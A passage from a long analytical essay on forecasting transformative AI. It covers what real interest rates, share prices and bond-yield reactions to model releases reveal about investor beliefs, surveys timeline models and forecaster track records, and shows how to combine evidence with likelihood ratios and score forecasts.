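A boom can also leave rates low if the people who save do not share in it. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 20% a year. They would lend only at 21% or more. Workers who fear losing their jobs expect their consumption to shrink by 2% a year, so they would lend at any rate above −1%. The owners will bid up the rate if they want to borrow against their future wealth and can do so freely. Otherwise, the workers' saving will keep it low.

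Chow and colleagues reply that prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the newly rich would influence them most. They also think growth above 30% would be impossible unless the whole economy benefited. The wealth argument works only if rich people respond by borrowing more or saving less, but many of them already save much of their income.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Maresca that models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors expect from shares rises from 6% to over 20%. The model shows that low rates are compatible with very rapid growth, although its growth rate is well below 30% and it does not show that this will happen.

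Extra money may also remain just as useful to people as their consumption rises. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people could only buy more of what they have now, they would soon have little use for another dollar, but if AI created treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save as much as possible to pay for them. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new goods could remove the effect of good AI on interest rates, though not the effect of expected extinction. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compared with everyone else's.

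A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks most investors who foresaw an AI boom would expect extra money to become less valuable to them. If so, low rates are still some evidence that investors do not foresee a boom, even though nobody can calculate their beliefs from rates alone.

Moderate real rates are therefore a reason to put less weight on near-certain predictions of explosive growth within a few years, but only a weak reason to lower a probability of 10% or 20%. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth by 2036 a 20% chance, and thinks real rates as moderate as today's are 70% likely if it is coming and 85% likely if it is not. Seeing today's rates should then lower the forecaster's estimate only to about 17%.

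### Why share prices are a worse source

Share prices seem a more natural place to look for beliefs about AI. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* starts from the idea that a company with superintelligent AI could capture a large part of the world's income, so anyone who sees a 10% chance of this within ten years should want to own shares in the leading developers. But a share price combines the chance of success with several other unknowns.

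A safe bond makes a fixed payment, so its price depends only on how much investors value future money. A share's price also depends on how much of the gain from AI goes to shareholders, who could get nothing if a government took over the industry. Shares would also be worthless if AI killed everyone, so rising hopes and rising fears about AI can cancel out in share prices, even though both would raise real interest rates.

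Even shared prosperity does not have a clear effect. If dividends grow at a constant rate g forever, a share is worth its next dividend multiplied by 1 / (r − g). Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises r, the rate at which investors discount them. With no uncertainty and ρ at 3%, the results are:

| γ | Price as a multiple of the dividend, 2% growth | Price as a multiple of the dividend, 4% growth |
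|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 |

The same good news doubles the share price, leaves it unchanged or lowers it by more than a quarter, depending on γ. Economists disagree on the right value. Chow and colleagues report that studies of the whole economy often use a γ above 1, while studies of asset prices typically use one below 1. A study of mortgage borrowers implies a γ of about 10, which would make share prices fall steeply on news of faster growth.

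The choice of shares also matters. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, a private company such as OpenAI could have built transformative AI without visibly moving an index of public companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which made one leading developer's value easier to observe but did not separate the probability of success from the size of the reward. If Anthropic's entire $1.75 trillion value rested on transformative AI, that could reflect a 10% chance of the company being worth $17.5 trillion or a 50% chance of it being worth $3.5 trillion, in today's money and after allowing for risk.

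## Reading bond market reactions to new models

We can infer little about investors' beliefs from the level of interest rates, because nobody knows what rates would be if no one expected transformative AI. Measuring the change in yields around a dated event largely avoids this problem. That unknown rate hardly moves in a few weeks, so it nearly cancels when we subtract the yield before the event from the yield after it.

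Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (June 2026) reports that Treasury yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because technology companies had sold so many bonds to pay for data centres. That borrowing goes on for months, so it should affect the weeks around a new model's release about as much as any other weeks.

### What the method needs

An event study measures how prices change around a set of dated events, here the releases of new AI models. It works only if investors learn something new about AI from the releases. Prices already reflect what investors expected, so an excellent model that everyone predicted should not change yields. The method can therefore show which way investors revised their beliefs, but not what they believed before.

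The other condition is that no other important news systematically arrives with the releases. Some other news always arrives around a release, but if it is unrelated to AI, it should push yields up about as often as down. Suppose it typically moves a yield by 0.4 percentage points over 12 weeks. We could then learn almost nothing about the effect of a release from a single case, but the average over 30 separate releases would typically be off by only 0.4 / √30, or about 0.07 points.

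### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. They chose these developers because they most often ranked near the top of Arena, a site where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. For each date, they tracked the yields of ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds from 30 trading days before the release to 30 trading days after it, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

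Because the windows overlap, they used a regression to divide each day's change in yield among the nearby releases:

Δy(t) = Σ α(j) + error

The sum covers every release whose window includes day t, and j is the number of trading days since that release. A day five days after one release and ten days before another counts towards both α(5) and α(−10). Adding up all the α values gives the total change around a typical release.

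Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often the random dates produced changes as extreme as the real ones. The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year.

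That assumption fails if developers respond to one another, for instance by hurrying out a model after a rival's launch. A time-shift test allows for such bunching. It keeps the real release dates and shifts the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The test assumes that yields behave similarly throughout, and it needs yields from long after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

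They then sorted the releases by whether each brought good or bad news about the pace of progress, using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will be announced. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of release for 17 models and later for 13. The table gives the probability of seeing changes as extreme as the real ones if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

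| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for a fall in the weeks closest to a release is fairly strong. The evidence that it lasts six weeks is weaker, and across all 30 releases the six-week fall could easily be chance. The falls were significant only after the good news.

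A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. A more direct test compares the size of the change in the Metaculus date with the size of the change in yields. In the 15-day windows, the further the date moved forward, the more yields tended to fall, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year inflation-linked bonds (1 would be a perfect match). In the 30-day windows, the correlation was 0.22, which is not significant.

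Another puzzle is that yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "good" releases and by 0.5 points even around the "bad" ones. Nearly all of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the probability has since stayed above 95%.

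### Whether something else moved yields

The most obvious alternative explanation is other economic news. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which sent investors into safe bonds. But Andrews and Farboodi found similar results when they left out any single date. When they left out two or three, yields still fell after good news, although with some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant.

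They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. In another check, they drew their random dates only from days with scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. The falls after good news remained significant for long bonds in both checks. The falls also appeared separately in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, though these estimates were less precise. Adding Meta and DeepSeek brought the number of dates to 44 and weakened the pattern, but did not eliminate it.

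These checks make a single accident an unlikely explanation. They give less assurance about the choice of sample, which has changed between versions of the paper. The first version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used only dates in 2023 and 2024, partly to avoid the disturbance from American tariff announcements in 2025. The latest version uses 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025. In the model Andrews and Farboodi use to interpret the falls, the average release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.132 percentage points in the first version, 0.208 in the September 2025 version, and 0.098 in the latest, so the estimate has changed in size but not in direction.

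### Why would good news lower yields?

In the simple theory, expecting transformative AI sooner raises interest rates. An increase in the chance of transformative AI from 10% to 11% should add about 0.11 percentage points to the yield on a 10-year bond. The typical model release instead lowered yields by about that much.

On one reading, the simple theory holds and investors lowered their forecasts of economic growth. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the rates that investors implicitly set today for loans that start in ten years and last one to ten years. A change in expected growth shifts all of these rates equally. Greater uncertainty about growth compounds over time, so it would lower the rates on longer loans more. The rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per model release at every loan length, so uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall. If γ, which measures people's dislike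 of uneven consumption, is 2, expected annual growth fell by 0.098 / 2, or 0.049 percentage points, per release.

Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.47 points, which would cancel most of an ordinary growth rate of 2%. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves find the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. If the reading is right, a forecaster who defines transformative AI by economic growth should expect it later. But it would not show that capable systems are further away, because investors could expect AI to improve quickly and still do little for consumption.

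Investors might instead have come to think that an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, was less likely. To explain the whole fall, their estimate of the yearly chance would have to drop by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points over all 30. Unless that estimate rose again between releases, it must have started at 2.93% a year or higher, which is at least about 26% over a decade. This reading would lengthen a timeline, though forecasters cannot tell from bond prices which of the two outcomes investors had come to think less likely.

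A lower chance of an extreme outcome also cannot be the whole explanation. Such an outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds worthless. If it becomes less likely, an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day rise in price by the same percentage. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones, significantly so at maturities of nine years or more. Something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

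### Readings in which AI is going well

Both of those readings are hard to reconcile with the Metaculus results, because yields fell most when forecasters thought progress had sped up. Other economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields.

The gains from AI may go to people who already own shares, while the people who hold safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. That extra saving would lower yields, so falling yields are compatible with a shorter timeline. Maresca's 2026 model, which combines rapid growth with a very low safe rate, works roughly in this way. However, the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces describes the effect on bond yields as "negative and muted" at every maturity, so it may be too small to explain the observed falls. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before transformative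 AI arrives, and finds that their beliefs could push interest rates up. Both models rest on reasonable assumptions, but their effects on interest rates have opposite signs.

Rich people also tend to save a larger share of their income, so gains that go mainly to them increase the supply of savings. In the model of Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, the long-run interest rate is

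R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners and θ is how strongly wealth makes them want to save. With ρ at 4% and θW at 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth grows by half, it falls to 1.6%. This reading also allows a shorter timeline, because AI really does make the economy more productive.

But in Caballero's July 2026 version, rates rise during the investment boom and fall only after companies have built enough capital. If that were the main cause, good news should raise short-term yields and lower only long-term ones. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities. In Wachter and Wachter's model, which they fitted to AI investment, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point.

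The third possibility is that AI makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, starts from official US budget estimates. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect, leaving much more money to repay bondholders.

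They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. Around the 17 releases they discuss, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days, which would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release. This reading explains the size of the falls without dramatic changes in belief, but it implies very little about transformative AI. The calculation is also rough, since elsewhere the article gives a fall of 1.01 points for the same extra growth. Congress might also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

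Some evidence supports the idea. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for lending over a long period. Safer government finances could cause that. But if investors had become more confident of repayment, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen, and it did not change clearly around releases in Andrews and Farboodi's data. This insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation, so investors might only have become less worried that the government would inflate its debts away. But less worry about inflation cannot explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

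### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases between November 2022 and August 2025.

Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower in the second and third weeks after a closed release than 15 trading days before it. They rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. The gap between closed and open releases is statistically strong, but the rise after open releases is less certain and can't be distinguished from zero in some checks. The gap is roughly half as large for inflation-linked bonds, so changes in expected inflation account for part of it. When Björkegren combined all 47 releases, the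 average effect was close to zero.

Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, and many come from China, but neither difference explained the result. Björkegren also found no clear difference in how yields moved between releases that made the Metaculus forecast date earlier and those that made it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because good news about closed models and good news about open ones could move yields in opposite directions and cancel out. Björkegren's estimates for the separate groups are consistent with this but far too imprecise to confirm it.

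The difference in how yields react to open and closed models fits the idea that yields depend on who gets the gains. A closed model may enrich its developer's shareholders, who save much of the money, while an open one lets many firms build their own products and borrow to do so. The difference is harder to explain if investors care mainly about how soon transformative AI will arrive, because strong open and closed models should then move yields in the same direction.

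### How much weight the method can bear

The 30 releases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because more than half came in one year and their windows overlap. Only about 13 windows of 61 trading days fit into the whole period without overlapping. With 13 separate windows instead of 30, the typical error in the earlier example rises from 0.07 to 0.11 percentage points, about as large as the average fall. The regression divides the overlapping days among the releases, but this doesn't add independent evidence, and it assumes that every release has the same effect.

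The timing is also a problem, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders do see models early. METR had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Rumours could spread from these testers, but two or three weeks is a long lead, and Treasury trading volume did not change unusually. Nvidia's share price did not clearly respond to good or bad news either, although its sales depend on AI far more than the Treasury's finances do. Opposing effects could have cancelled out, but the lack of a clear reaction is still a reason to doubt that these dates brought major news.

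Well-informed investors also shouldn't make the same mistake 30 times. If they had learned from earlier releases, later surprises should have gone in both directions. Björkegren calculates that Andrews and Farboodi's earlier estimates implied that the 2023 and 2024 releases had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. If so, anyone who could guess the release dates would have made a lot of money by buying long-term bonds beforehand.

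A forecaster can reasonably conclude that AI news probably affects the Treasury market, and so that some investors expect AI to have effects well beyond the technology industry. But the falls in yields don't justify changing a forecast date, because their possible explanations have different implications for timing. Lower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome would suggest a later arrival. Gains for owners and more saving by the rich are compatible with an earlier one, and government debt could become safer with only a slight rise in growth. Even the correct explanation would show only the direction in which investors revised their expectations, not the year they had in mind.

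The models released in 2026 allow a cleaner test, because researchers can fix the list of developers, the length of the window, the Metaculus rule and the split between open and closed models before they look at yields. If yields keep falling by about 0.1 points after good news about closed models, chance will be a much less plausible explanation for the earlier pattern. If the falls disappear, that pattern probably depended heavily on the particular dates and analytical choices used.

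## Combining the evidence into a timeline

Capability trends, outside results, other people's forecasts and market prices don't all point to the same date. To combine them, a forecaster can define an event, take a starting probability from a trend model, and adjust it for each piece of evidence. The size of each adjustment depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not.

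### An event that someone can check

Transformative AI is too loosely defined for forecasts of it to be scored, so this example uses a narrower event that might lead to it: by 31 December 2029, AI can do the tasks that took up 99% of researchers' working time at some leading AI developer before AI could help. An outside assessor with access to the company, such as METR, decides whether this has happened. Fixing the list of tasks matters because Claude can write 90% of a company's code without doing 90% of its research.

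Many published forecasts predict when something will happen that nobody can observe. For example, the AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company will ever face that choice, so people could argue for years about whether the automated coder has arrived.

### The AI Futures Project's model

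The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed timeline models. Its 33 inputs cover the growth of computing power and research staff, how hard software improvements are to find, and how quickly AI takes over coding and then the choice of what to research.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. One input, which determines whether the horizon's growth speeds up, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. A simple version needs only three numbers:

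months left = D × log₂((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

U_now is today's uplift, U_end is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, put U_now at 2, U_end at 20 and D at 5 months. Uplift would then reach 20 after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. The date moves to November 2027 if D is 3.5 months, and to May 2029 if today's uplift is only 1.2. Raising U_end to 32 adds less than four months. Today's uplift and its growth rate therefore affect the date most, and both estimates rely heavily on what Anthropic's employees say about their own speed.

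All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters admit that their existing views may have influenced such choices, so the agreement is weak evidence for those dates. The full model gave a 70% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, lowered this to 60% because he thought the model was too confident.

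The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's earlier models had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The biggest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with AI at this level would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without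 AI.

One of their methods keeps only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matches METR's estimate. Half of those reach the superhuman researcher by February 2027. Most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Filtering simulations in this way treats METR's very uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if AI's true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were smaller. The chance that the true speed-up is that large would then rise from 4% to only 14%. The surprisingly high estimate may also mean that the model was wrong, which would make its remaining simulations less trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

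### Kwa's eight inputs

Kwa built a much simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is how efficiently software uses computing power, and S′ is how fast S is growing. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. In the first equation, people work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when AI takes over half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra people and extra computing power help, and a higher β makes each improvement harder to find than the last. In the second equation, σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its test results. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half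 the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. C × S was therefore growing 13-fold a year. To get from 37.5% to 99%, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks has to rise from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold, which requires C × S to grow by a factor of

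165^(1/v)

Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. In the middle of that range, C × S must grow about two-million-fold. At 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, which gives a date in autumn 2031. The ends of the range give dates at the start of 2029 and in spring 2034. The full model's median is later than the mid-range date, in mid to late 2032, partly because improvements get harder to find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

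β and v affect the date most. A β of 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, gives a date of 2034, and the date falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. The relative importance of people and computing power hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly.

Kwa made several cautious assumptions. For example, AI never automates every task, and the model ignores the possibility that AI becomes better than people at choosing research directions. But the inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa can't test the model on earlier years because AI did so little research before 2025. The spread of the model's results accounts for uncertainty about the inputs but not for the chance that the equations are wrong.

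### A starting probability

Neither model's published results give the chance of the example event by the end of 2029, so we have to estimate it. In Kwa's model, four years of 13-fold growth are enough only if 1/v is about 2 or less, which is near the bottom of its range. That makes the chance roughly 10%, including some allowance for a low β.

The superhuman researcher is the milestone in the AI Futures Project's model that is closest to the example event. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. Halstead gave a 60% chance of reaching the automated-coder milestone, which is easier, by January 2030. A fair reading of the group's view is that the example event has about a 40% chance of happening.

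The midpoint is 25%. Kwa based his model on the other, so the two are not independent, but they differ enough to show how uncertain the starting point is.

### Updating on new evidence

The rule for updating is simplest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the event is coming) / P(evidence if it is not)

A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Only evidence from after mid-August 2026 should count, because the August model already used older results, including AI companies' revenue.

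Anthropic's record flotation is only weak evidence that AI will automate research by 2029. If that were going to happen, investors would probably be eager to buy shares in a leading developer. But they would also want shares in a company whose revenue was multiplying, whatever they thought about 2029. If the flotation was 80% likely with automation by 2029 and 70% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.14 and the forecast rises from 25% to only 28%.

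The table gives similar judgements for the other evidence. The last column shows where each item alone would move a forecast of 25%.

| Evidence since mid-August 2026 | Likelihood if the event is coming | Likelihood if not | Ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find that AI has sped up research at a leading developer | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 40% |
| Models prove famous conjectures and finish week-long tasks on METR's new test | 75% | 50% | 1.50 | 33% |
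| METR's staff find none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 20% |
| Record flotation | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 28% |
| Ten-year real interest rate stays below 3% | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 24% |

The proofs and the new test deserve more weight than the flotation because enthusiasm affects them much less. Their ratio is still only 1.5, because models could excel at work with clear right answers but remain poor at the rest of research. The fall in bond yields around model releases gets a ratio of 1 because its possible explanations point in both directions.

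Multiplying the five ratios gives 2.44, which takes the odds from 0.33 to 0.81 and the forecast to 45%.

Each row should count a common cause only once. The first row covers METR's assessment of Anthropic and several other items that depend on it. Lifland and colleagues call the assessment the biggest reason for their new dates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but that finding came from the same visit. Given the assessment, the other items are about equally likely whether or not the event is coming, so their own ratios are close to 1. Counting all three separately, with a ratio of 2 each, would give 76% instead of 45%.

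The ratios are judgements, so a forecaster should try others. METR's assessment mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica points out, though it also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the assessment's ratio were 1.3 instead of 2, the final forecast would be 35%. The starting probability matters even more. With the same evidence, starting at 10% leads to 21%, and starting at 40% leads to 62%.

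The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. If there is a 15% chance that regulation, a voluntary pause or a funding collapse would delay the event past the deadline, the forecast falls from 45% to 38%.

### How forecasters have done

Past forecasts can show whether such numbers tend to be too high or too low. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", who have outstanding records of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group gave to the results that AI achieved.

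| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is a good reason to start from a trend model, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits simple rules.

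The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the same institute, has also underestimated the pace of capability progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

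The panel's long-range forecasts are much later than the AI Futures Project's. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet the experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. Part of the gap comes from comparing medians with averages, but the AGI question also uses a demanding definition. AI must beat nine in ten professionals on almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

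*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored many such forecasts in October. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score in September was 94%. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved in November 2026.

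Leaders of AI companies were among the few who expected AI to progress faster than it did. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75%. By August the project's range was 70% to 90%. At 65%, the period in which AI takes over AI research in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

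Errors can also differ within a single group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
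| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These records don't justify making every forecast earlier by a fixed amount. Forecasters who ignored trends underestimated progress, but several who already expected fast progress were about right on benchmarks or overestimated it. The 25% starting figure comes from models that already project recent growth forward, so correcting it for past pessimism would partly count the same evidence twice.

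### From automated research to a transformed economy

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a 2025 pilot study in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow if AI became good at AI research. They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

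The participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group considered beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks strong evidence, because many already expected it. Even an impressive result has a likelihood ratio near 1 if everyone expects it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

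The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The study asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to imagine a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. With so few participants, the exact medians are unreliable, but a disagreement this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

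This disagreement matters a great deal for a transformative AI timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives the automation of research by 2029 a 38% chance, and thinks it would have a 50% chance of transforming the economy by the end of 2034, compared with 10% otherwise. The chance of transformative AI by then is

0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.1 ≈ 25%

A sceptic who shares the same view of AI research but replaces the 50% and 10% with 10% and 3% gets 6%. The second step is also harder to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

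### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's record is the average over many questions.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 45% and reports it expects a score of 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45², or about 0.25. Reporting 80% to sound bold raises the expected score to 0.37.

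If we treat the four AI results from the 2022 tournament as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' probabilities score 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, where lower is better. Both are far worse than answering 50% every time. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one test than to four.

A forecast for 2029 can't be scored until the event happens or the deadline passes, so forecasters use shorter-range questions as a substitute. The evidence for this approach is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

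People with very different timelines can agree about next year's benchmark results and disagree about what those results would mean. If two forecasters both give 90% to a result that then happens, each gets a Brier score of 0.01, even if one gives a 2029 event 70% and the other gives it 10%. Near-term questions are useful for a long-range forecast only when people with different timelines would answer them differently.

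### Signs fixed in advance

Before a result is known, a forecaster should write down how likely it is if the forecast event is coming and how likely it is if the event is not. Suppose the forecast for the 2029 event is 45%, and a model completing month-long tasks by the end of 2027 is 70% likely if the event is coming and 35% likely if it is not. Seeing such a model by then would raise the forecast to 62%, and not seeing one would lower it to 27%. The first outcome is 51% likely, so the average of the two updated forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 45%. A forecaster who expects the next result to raise the forecast on average should therefore raise it now.

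Kwa's model suggests a threshold for the share of research that AI does. If C × S grows at a constant rate and AI's share of research tasks rises from 37.5% in January 2026 to 99% at the end of 2029, that share should be about 88% at the end of 2027. With the middle value of 1/v, it would be only 78%.

The table applies to the 2029 event. The date for OpenAI's loss leaves time for its older models' shortfall to stop mattering. The share-price row is meant to keep forecasters from reacting to the market.

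| Sign | Threshold | Date | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
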